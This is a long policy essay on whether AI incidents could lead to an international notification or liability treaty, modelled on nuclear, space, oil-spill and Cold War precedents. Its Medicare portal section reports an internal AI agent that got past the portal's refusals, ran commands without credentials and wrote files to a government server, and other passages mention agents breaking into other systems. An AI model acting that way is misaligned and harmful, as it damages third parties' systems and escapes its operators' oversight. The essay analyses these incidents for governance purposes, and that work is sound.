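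Neither text is a treaty, and the articles on prevention cover only harm from an activity's "physical consequences". Fallout and fumes clearly qualify. A blackout caused by an AI agent might, but the theft of bank records probably would not. States also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace at all. Australia's published position is that a state should take reasonable steps to stop an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and is able to stop it. The American government said, in a statement that the UN published in 2021, that it had not found enough state practice to support a general legal duty of this kind. Foreign victims would most naturally rely on such a duty, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

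Space law is stricter. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state responsible for its companies' activities in space as well as its own, and requires it to authorise and supervise them. The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies. Under a 1972 treaty, the launching state must pay for damage on the ground without any proof of fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. A similar rule for AI would make states clearly responsible for their companies' AI. But there was hardly any private space industry in 1967, so governments were accepting responsibility for very little private activity. Today the American and Chinese governments would be taking on the risks of companies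 that already have hundreds of millions of users.

The Soviet Union owned the Chernobyl reactor, but no state brought a legal claim against it over the accident. The law was uncertain, no court had jurisdiction without Soviet consent, and governments with reactors of their own had reason to avoid setting a precedent. Britain reserved its right to claim but never used it, and compensated its own farmers, as West Germany did. State ownership therefore matters less than the objection suggests. The Soviet Union did accept duties about future accidents, and the home state of a private AI company can do that too.

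### The Torrey Canyon

The 1967 Torrey Canyon oil spill is the best evidence that a private company's accident can lead to a binding agreement. On 18 March, the tanker ran onto a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly with about 119,000 tons of crude oil, which spread to beaches in Cornwall, Guernsey and Brittany. The ship belonged to a company in Bermuda, flew the Liberian flag and had an Italian crew. The Union Oil Company of California had it on a long lease, and BP had hired it for the voyage. Deciding which state should answer for the spill was almost as hard as it would be for an AI agent.

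The British government had few clear rights. The wreck lay in international waters, so it was doubtful whether Britain could lawfully destroy a foreign ship there. Britain eventually sent aircraft to bomb the wreck and burn the oil. Compensation was also hard to get. The owner asked an American court to limit its liability to 50 dollars, the value of the one surviving lifeboat. British lawyers had to wait for a sister ship to call at Singapore before they could serve a claim on it. The owner and Union Oil settled in November 1969 for 3 million pounds, which Britain and France shared.

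#### How the treaties work

On 29 November 1969, a conference in Brussels adopted two conventions on oil pollution from ships. One allows a coastal state to act against a foreign ship on the high seas when an accident threatens that state with serious oil pollution. The other, on civil liability, settles who pays for pollution damage.

Governments signed the liability convention, but the shipowner pays. The owner is liable for pollution damage whether or not anyone was careless, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. In return, the convention capped the bill at about 14 million dollars per accident, unless the owner was personally at fault. The states that joined it have to make the rule effective, in several ways:

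- They may not let a ship under their own flag trade with more than 2,000 tons of oil on board unless it has insurance and a certificate to prove it.
- They must check that ships of any flag that use their ports are insured too.
- Their courts must hear claims for damage on their territory, and victims may sue the insurer directly.
- They must enforce the judgments that courts in the other member states give.

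The shipowner's home state owes the victims a working system of insurance and courts, but not money. Owners cannot easily escape the treaty by registering in a country outside it, because the port check means they would still need a certificate to deliver oil to a member state. An AI treaty along these lines would require states to make developers or operators carry insurance and to keep uninsured ones out of their markets.

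#### Why it took 32 months

The maritime conventions took more than six times as long as the nuclear ones. The responsible body, the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (now the International Maritime Organization), reacted quickly. Its council held a special session in early May 1967, about seven weeks after the wreck, and set up a legal committee. But unlike the IAEA in 1986, it had no finished guidelines to turn into a treaty.

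The subject was also harder because governments had to agree on who would pay. They disagreed about whether the shipowner or the owner of the oil should be liable, and whether victims should have to prove fault. Countries with large fleets worried about the cost of insurance. The conference put strict liability on the shipowner and promised a further convention, adopted in 1971, that would make companies receiving oil contribute to a compensation fund. The liability convention entered into force in 1975, eight years after the wreck.

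The Joint Protocol on nuclear liability took nearly as long after Chernobyl. Two cases are too few for a rule, but the delay probably has more to do with the subject, liability, than with private ownership. Governments can agree within months to warn each other, but they seem to take two or three years to agree on who pays.

In January 1969, before the conference, seven oil companies drew up a voluntary scheme under which tanker owners promised to repay governments for cleaning up spills. Governments still adopted the convention. AI companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, but these need not prevent a treaty if governments find them insufficient.

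A chemical fire in the same year as Chernobyl had a weaker effect. On 1 November 1986 a warehouse of the Swiss company Sandoz burned near Basel, and the firefighters' water washed tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine, killing fish far downstream. Neighbouring countries complained that Swiss warnings had come late. The Rhine states already had a joint commission, but the clean-up programme they agreed on in 1987 was not binding. A European convention on industrial accidents, which includes a duty to warn, followed in 1992. Sandoz paid compensation, so the other governments had less reason to negotiate about liability than Britain and France had in 1967.

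### The Medicare portal

The 2026 case closest to a dispute between states involved OpenAI and the Australian government. Most of the dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and texts a minister gave to parliament, and from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the transcript of Anthony Albanese's announcement.

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI researchers had an internal model look up public spending on medicines. It ran as an agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without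 an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts". The agency did not deal with the email until the following afternoon, and Albanese's office heard of it nine days after it arrived. The Early Notification Convention has permanent contact points to prevent this kind of delay.

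#### What Australia did

Albanese announced the breach on 24 September while in New York for the UN General Assembly. He had spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to express Australia's "extreme concern". He also set up a taskforce, referred the case to a parliamentary committee and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at the committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October and described new security measures (White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic also told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report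 such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties, and to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. The police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

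The review also suggested a new criminal offence that would apply when a company's model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This is close to due diligence, but the duty falls on the developer rather than its home state. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, explained that existing law might be inadequate because nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post about the review, points out that the recommendation only asks departments to consider such an offence.

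#### Why it stayed between Australia and a company

There is no public sign that Australia raised the breach with the US government, though it may have done so privately. Albanese complained to Altman. When he learned that OpenAI's agents had also got into American government websites, he called it further proof that the world needed to rein in AI, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing*. But the measures he announced were all domestic.

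A legal claim against the United States would have been weak. The harm was far less than the serious injury that the Trail Smelter arbitrators required. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". He also described the model's contact with three other Australian websites as "entirely normal", which is hard to reconcile with its failed attempt to get data from the health institute. It also wasn't obvious that the American government should have foreseen the breach, because the agent entered the portal about three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the same thing happened to a foreign government now, the American government would find it harder to argue that the breach was unforeseeable. But American government websites were also among the victims, so the United States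 could present itself as another injured party.

Australia also had political reasons to deal with the company. Its relations with Washington over technology were already tense, partly because of its ban on social media for children under 16, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI also gave Australia most of what a government would normally seek through diplomacy. The company answered the prime minister's call, sent an executive to parliament and did not dispute the facts. Moscow was much less helpful after Chernobyl in 1986, and so was the owner of the Torrey Canyon, who tried to pay only 50 dollars for the damage from the ship's oil spill.

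The strongest part of the objection is probably that a private company, not a state, would be running the AI. Angry governments could blame the company instead of its home state, and could punish it if it does business in their country. They are more likely to need a treaty if they can't punish the company or it can't pay for the damage. A blackout in several countries could easily do more damage than any AI company could pay for, so governments that got an apology and a fine from OpenAI might then ask the US government for the rest.

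### What a home state would have to do

An AI treaty modelled on the Early Notification Convention would make a company's home state responsible for warning other states. The home state would have to require its companies to report serious incidents promptly, and pass those reports on. It would also need the power to make a company stop a system and preserve its records, since otherwise it could warn other states but tell them little.

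Such a treaty might have made little difference in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to report to the US government within a few days of documenting the breach, Australia could have learned of it in mid-August, about four weeks earlier than it did. But if the treaty had covered only incidents of "safety significance" for another state, as the nuclear one does, OpenAI could have argued that reading file names on a statistics server did not qualify, and the US government might well have agreed.

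The Medicare breach was also legally simple, because one company had developed the model and was running it for its own research. Other arrangements would give the home state less control.

| How the model runs | Who could stop it | What the developer's home state could do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs it for itself | The developer | Require reports, order a shutdown, secure the records |
| The developer runs it in a data centre in a third country | The developer or the data centre | Give orders to its own company, and ask the other state to secure the computers |
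| Customers use it through the developer's service | The developer, by closing accounts | Make the developer keep records and identify customers |
| An open-weight model, run by a known company abroad | That company | Little after the release; the state where the company works has the power |
| An open-weight model, run by an unknown person | Nobody, until someone finds the computers | Help to investigate |

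If the model runs in a third country, both that country and the developer's home state have some authority over it, and each might leave the warning to the other. The words "jurisdiction or control" would cover both states, whereas article 2 refers to a single "State Party". An AI treaty could avoid the problem by requiring both to report. The data centre's state could seize computers but might know nothing about what was running on them, while the home state could question the developer's staff. A company might also move its work to a country outside the treaty. The tanker convention deals with that through the port check, but an AI agent can reach another country without passing through a port, as the model that entered the Medicare portal did over the internet. Governments could still bar uninsured companies from selling to their citizens, but this would mainly influence companies with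 customers there.

The home state's best opportunity to control an open-weight model comes before release, when it could require tests or forbid publication if the model proved too dangerous. After release, a duty to supervise the model would be meaningless, because even its developer cannot supervise it. The existing liability treaties would not help much, since they make the operator pay, and the nuclear ones expressly protect the companies that supply the reactor. If an AI treaty followed them, the company running an open-weight model would pay for the damage and the model's developer would not. This is reasonable if the operator is a hospital with insurance, but if it is a thief whose location is unknown, as in the South Korean bank attacks, the victims get nothing. Making developers liable for everything strangers do with their models would solve that problem, but it would probably end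 the publication of powerful open-weight models, an outcome many governments and companies would oppose.

A state may be responsible for harm done with an AI system even when the user is unknown. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Albania denied laying the mines, and nobody ever proved who did. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. A state that knew a criminal was using an AI system on its territory to attack foreign hospitals, and told nobody, would be in a similar position. Proving what the state knew would be difficult. The Court could infer Albania's knowledge from the close watch it had kept on a narrow strait. Few governments watch their data centres so closely, and a rule that depends on knowledge gives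 them some reason to avoid doing so.

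## Whether there is a forum, and whether the powers would use it

Governments would need a forum to negotiate a rule for reporting AI accidents to each other. In 1986 the IAEA had members from both Cold War blocs, lawyers who could draft a treaty, technical experts, and a governing body that could call a special session. No body that deals with AI has all four.

| Body | The United States and China | Can it produce binding text? | How fast could it act? |
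|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Experts from both, serving as individuals | No, it writes reports | It reports yearly |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Both may attend | No, its chairs write a summary | It meets once a year |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Only the United States belongs | No | Staff can confer at any time |
| Council of Europe | The United States signed its AI convention; China took no part | Yes | The convention took about two years to negotiate |
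| World AI Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese proposal | The United States is unlikely to join | That would depend on its founding text | Unclear |
| UN Security Council | Both are permanent members with a veto | Yes, for all UN members | It can meet within a day |
| US-China dialogue on AI | Both, and nobody else | Yes, if both governments wanted to | Its channel for incidents is still in preparation |

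### What the existing bodies could do

The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. Neither deals with military AI. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, much as climate scientists do for governments. The Assembly planned the first Dialogue for Geneva in early July 2026, just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It planned the second for New York in 2027, so a government that wanted to raise the breach at the Dialogue would have had to wait a year.

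The American government does not want the UN in this role. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, also warns that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus tends to water texts down. That is true, but the IAEA conference also worked by consensus in 1986 and still produced a treaty, though a watered-down one.

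The safety and security institutes are the closest equivalent to the IAEA's technical experts. Since November 2024 several governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, have run a network through which these institutes test models together. Some institutes have agreements with AI companies that let them examine models no other outsiders can. But they are technical offices and cannot negotiate for their governments. They are also small: the British government gave its institute £100 million for two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than the major AI companies spend in a week. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach came from private organisations, not from the institutes.

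Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes a formal role in emergencies, with teams of experts who could work across borders after an accident. They suggest starting with allies that already share intelligence. That would be easiest to set up, but it would leave out China, whose consent would matter most in a treaty.

Governments have shown that they can write a binding agreement on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. The United States helped to negotiate it and signed it that September, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. The convention might not have covered the accidents of 2026. It exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The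 Hugging Face breach happened during a test and the Medicare breach during internal research, so governments could have argued for months about whether the exemption applied.

China has offered its own alternatives. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping called for a "symphony of international cooperation" at the Shanghai AI conference a year later, and has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Much of this is about giving poorer countries access to AI, and little of it is about accidents. China's foreign ministry also wants the UN to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway'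 for global governance*. The United States voted against a UN panel of scientists and is unlikely to prefer an organisation in Shanghai.

The Security Council could move faster than the IAEA did. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, it ordered every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Such a resolution is not a treaty, because states do not sign or ratify it, but it binds them all. The five permanent members could agree in 2001 because they all feared the same enemy. An accident caused by one of their own companies would not give them a common enemy, but a terrorist group that used AI to make a pathogen would. Analysts quoted by AFP before the Beijing summit in May 2026 thought that Trump and Xi both feared such an attack (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*).

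### The responses of September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at the Beijing summit to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, before OpenAI's accidents in June and July. The main worry then was Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The accidents later gave the dialogue an obvious subject.

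Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the first day, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council in New York on the risks of AI, but a briefing doesn't commit the council to anything. The more important talks were between the US and Chinese governments. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had just held their first AI dialogue, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

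When the visit ended, both sides announced an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version. The two governments also promised a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Trump insists on calling the subject "super intelligence" and reported that Xi liked the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*). Wu (2026) wrote in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit brought no major breakthrough, although some experts thought the working groups might stop problems from escalating.

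The announcement left out details the channel would need to work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The Early Notification Convention specifies which incidents it covers in article 1 and what states must disclose in article 5.

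Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports experts' views on which incidents the channel would handle and what it would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason for a call. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and both would then need a common threshold and some technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that anything involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

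Chan's threshold would have excluded both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, while Triolo's might have included them if the victims had been Chinese. The experts in Vienna faced the same choice, and most of them accepted "radiological safety significance" over the simpler Swiss rule. A high threshold is easier to agree on, but the two sides could learn to use the channel through minor incidents.

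#### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal safety controls, outside auditors and board committees to check compliance. No court can enforce these promises. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

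Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Some controls should keep models from accessing other systems "in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face.

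The accord resembles INPO, the American power companies' own inspection body. INPO worked fairly well because a badly run plant endangered the whole industry's reputation, and the AI companies have a similar interest. But foreign governments are not part of the accord. If an auditor finds that an American model has been breaking into computers in Brazil, the Brazilian government will depend on the company or the White House to tell it.

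### November: guardrails and chips

In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the United States had established the dialogue with China "at President Trump's direction". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state news report, paraphrases him as saying the two governments were still setting up the channel, which would let either side "promptly warn the other". He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

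Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer co-ordination to keep AI under human control, and the details of the incident channel were still to come, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report. The meeting took place eight weeks after the announcement. In 1986, the experts finished two treaties within twelve weeks of the IAEA Board's request for drafts.

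Trump's position changed within two days, at least in tone. At the summit he told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", meaning super intelligence. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Perhaps he sees no contradiction, because he objects to rules that many countries write together and does not see a deal between two leaders that way. If so, a treaty that dozens of states negotiate in Vienna or Geneva would face an objection that a bilateral agreement would not.

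Bessent named one concrete result, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to fire nuclear weapons. However, neither side put it in a written statement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). An unwritten promise may mean something between two leaders who get on well, but nobody else can know its terms, and it may not outlast Trump's presidency, which has two years left.

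Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, and observers expected more friction before a trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). By early December the two governments were arguing about American warnings to companies that do business in China, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

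#### The midterm elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and take control in January. From then on, Trump's nominees will need Democratic votes in the Senate (Hanson 2026, *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*). Some Democrats want much more than notification, including a pause in advanced AI development.

The elections probably affect domestic law more than diplomacy. The president decides whether to negotiate a treaty, and the Senate can approve one only if two-thirds of the senators voting agree, so the Democrats would still need many Republicans. They could pass a bill requiring companies to report incidents, the first step that Triolo said the channel needs, but Trump could veto it. Their best chance may be to attach it to something he wants. The elections may also have changed what he wants, since voters from both parties showed they opposed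 unlimited building of data centres.

### The case that a crisis would break the deadlock

In a study published in March 2026, before the breaches and the summits, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding rules on advanced AI are close to impossible in normal times. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it gains little by binding itself abroad. China will not let outsiders examine confidential models and training methods. Most other governments want investment and fear that regulation would drive it away. A crisis could change this, because leaders would have to decide quickly, opponents would find it harder to block action, and doing nothing would suddenly look worse.

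They do not think every crisis would be enough. From the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry attack and COVID-19, they derive four factors that determine what a crisis leads to.

The Option Space lists four factors. The first is framing, meaning whether people see an isolated failure or a threat to everyone. The second is authority, meaning whether someone others accept as legitimate can make decisions quickly. The other two are institutions that can carry out decisions and aligned incentives. Wilkinson and colleagues add that crises speed institutions up but rarely create them, and that reforms last only if the important governments and companies gain from them.

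In the week before the Shenzhen summit, Microsoft's services failed for hundreds of millions of users around the world, a nationwide halt to US air travel disrupted more than 18,000 flights, and several banks had outages. Security experts thought that companies had been rushing to repair software flaws that AI tools had found, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). The top US intelligence official ruled out a co-ordinated attack and described separate failures connected with maintenance and technical changes. Trump then replaced his national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. One could call the episode an AI crisis with victims in many countries, but the government treated it as several technical faults and a personnel problem. Trump announced the joint guardrails in the same week, and the outages may have made him more willing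 to, though he did not say so.

#### How well the study's cases support it

The study finds the most success in the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Central banks and finance ministries already existed, all the major economies were in trouble at once, and everyone roughly understood how the losses were spreading. The G20 became the main forum for economic policy, and governments created the Financial Stability Board and Basel III, a set of stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold. But neither is a binding agreement. Governments chose to put Basel III into their own laws, and the Board cannot compel its members to do anything. The case is good evidence that a crisis can lead to useful co-operation, but it only weakly supports the idea that a crisis leads to a treaty.

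WannaCry gives even less support. Wilkinson and colleagues count it as a success in Britain, where the government centralised its response to cyberattacks, but concede that it "produced minimal international governance". They count COVID-19 as a failure, which they attribute to the dispute over its origin, distrust of experts, competition for vaccines and the search for someone to blame.

They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it harms all the major powers equally. This fits the 2008 financial crisis but not Chernobyl, which hurt the Soviet Union most and the United States hardly at all. Unequal harm may be less of an obstacle when governments give up little by accepting a rule. The United States lost little by promising to report nuclear accidents, whereas governments that agree to hold their banks to stricter standards want to know that their rivals' banks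 face the same costs.

The study's advice on preparation stands up better, because the 1986 negotiators did have most of their material ready. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend draft agreements that governments can adapt to the crisis when it comes, and cite a precedent. American officials had a text on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. The UN's Global Dialogue could be a place for informal talks on such drafts. They also recommend:

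- emergency contacts between governments, like the Cold War hotline
- secure ways for AI companies to share information with governments
- built-in means of shutting AI systems down
- joint investigations, so that allies announce the same cause
- exercises in which officials rehearse a crisis

They add that smaller powers such as Switzerland, Singapore and Qatar could supply neutral meeting places and the votes that decide close questions.

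The American and Chinese governments have begun work on the emergency contacts without a catastrophe. So the study was a little too pessimistic about what governments can do in normal times, although the two have not agreed on anything binding. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

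### The case that a disaster would make the rivalry worse

A disaster could also push the two governments further apart. Their leaders' first thought might just as well be to find out who was to blame as to prevent another disaster. People who expect a treaty assume that prevention would come first.

If a criminal used a Chinese open-weight model to cut off electricity in Chicago, American politicians would blame China for releasing the model and demand stricter controls on chips. Bessent already reasons this way, and said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. On this view, a worse attack would strengthen the case for moving faster. If an American company's agent shut down hospitals in Shanghai, the Chinese government would want the company's records, and the US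 government might refuse to give its main competitor records of its most advanced technology.

Hostile measures are also easier to adopt than a treaty, because they don't need the other side's agreement. The Commerce Department tightened its export controls on 16 November without asking anyone abroad, and China can just as easily restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. After a disaster, officials use whatever is ready, and Washington and Beijing both have punitive measures that are far better prepared than any draft agreement.

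An accident might even increase military interest in the technology. If AI agents blacked out a large country, defence ministries elsewhere would learn that such a weapon works, and that a rival might soon have it.

The best historical example of blame and secrecy is the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals. In April 1979 spores escaped from a military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused it of breaking the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, which Soviet officials denied for more than a decade. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible. The accident did not lead to a new agreement, and the 1972 treaty still has no inspectors.

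The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and the Chernobyl accident happened seven years apart in the same secretive country, the Soviet Union. The truth about Sverdlovsk would have revealed a banned weapons programme, and the wind did not carry the spores into another country. Chernobyl was a power station, and its fallout had already reached Sweden. An accident with a company's AI agents would be more like Chernobyl, provided the company was not working for the armed forces at the time. An accident with a military system would probably be concealed, as Sverdlovsk was. But the same models can be used for both civilian and military work, and both governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security.

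### Rivals and accidents in the Cold War

A disaster can lead to both blame and agreement, as one did during the Cold War. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Moscow at first avoided admitting it, then claimed that the plane had been spying. It vetoed a Security Council resolution about the incident and secretly kept the flight recorders until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Relations with the United States were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

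Yet in May 1984, eight months later, the member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization unanimously adopted an amendment to the main treaty on civil aviation that bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. As in 1986, both blocs belonged to an organisation that could call a special session, and the rule was easy to accept because no government wanted to defend shooting at passengers. Ratification was slow, and the amendment entered into force only in 1998.

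Rivals have also made agreements about accidents without a disaster to prompt them. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement to tell each other immediately about any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement came out of arms control talks. It is a closer model for the US-China channel than the 1986 conventions, because it involved only the two main powers and covered weapons.

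Hostile measures need not rule out agreement either. In 1986 Western governments were restricting exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and did not relax the restrictions for the sake of nuclear safety. When the United States signed the two conventions on 26 September, the Soviet authorities were still preventing an American journalist, Nicholas Daniloff, from leaving Moscow. They had arrested him for spying a few weeks earlier, after the FBI arrested a Soviet employee of the UN. So the new chip controls and the spying scandal at Nvidia in November 2026 do not prove that the United States and China cannot agree on AI accidents.

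The comparison has limits. By 1971 neither superpower expected to win the nuclear arms race outright, whereas McGuire says that the United States is ahead in AI and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In 1986 the subject was civil reactors, about which the two countries had fairly little to hide, but a warning about an AI accident might reveal what a company's most advanced model can do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

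Military channels between the United States and China have a mixed record. The two countries' navies and air forces have met under a maritime safety agreement since 1998, including in November 2026, when the Chinese navy called the talks "candid, practical and constructive" (Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). But in August 2022 China cancelled these meetings to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

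An AI incident channel that rests on a press statement would be easy to cancel. A state leaving the Early Notification Convention must give a year's notice, and during that year it must still warn its neighbours of nuclear accidents that could affect them, even if it is in a dispute with them.

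## What a treaty written in months could contain

In 1986 governments quickly agreed to warn and help each other in nuclear accidents, but binding rules on reactor safety took eight years. Negotiators would face a similar choice after an AI disaster. They could require states to report AI accidents to each other, which would be a small burden on governments. Or they could limit the development of dangerous systems, which would be a heavy burden on the leading companies and require outsiders to check their work. Drafts or models exist for both kinds of agreement.

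### Turning the Early Notification Convention into an AI treaty

Most of the convention's articles would need only small changes. The first article, which defines the accidents that states must report, would be the hardest to adapt.

#### What would count as an accident

In the Centre for International Law's text, the trigger in article 1 is "a release of radioactive material". The drafters set no minimum amount, but they could have, because laboratories in different countries measure radioactivity in the same units.

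AI accidents have no such quantity. An agent that reads file names on an Australian server and one that blacks out a city may both have started by breaking into a computer, and no instrument shows which of them other governments should hear about. A treaty would have to describe the events it covers in words, and drafters could choose from at least four descriptions:

- Serious harm, such as deaths or the failure of essential services. California and the EU define reportable incidents roughly this way.
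- A control incident, a term from voluntary guidance that three American government agencies published on 16 October 2026. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that it means a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker having told it to.
- Unauthorised entry by an AI system into a computer in another country.
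- Emergency measures, such as shutting a system down because it is out of control. This adapts the rule that Switzerland proposed in 1986.

Three events from 2026 show how much the choice matters.

| Trigger | Hugging Face breach | Medicare portal | South Korean bank attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | No | No | Probably not |
| Control incident | Yes | Yes, if the breach was "significant" | No, a person seems to have directed the attack |
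| Unauthorised entry abroad | No, both companies are American | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency measures | Yes, once OpenAI noticed | No, since OpenAI did not notice for weeks | No, nobody could shut the tools down |

Serious harm is the easiest reporting trigger to agree on but the least useful, because a warning should arrive while other countries can still protect themselves. Unauthorised entry would be far too broad a trigger. *Les incidents impliquant des IA se comptent en dizaines de milliers* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents already number in the tens of thousands and that nobody knows the true scale. If states reported them all, officials would soon stop reading the reports.

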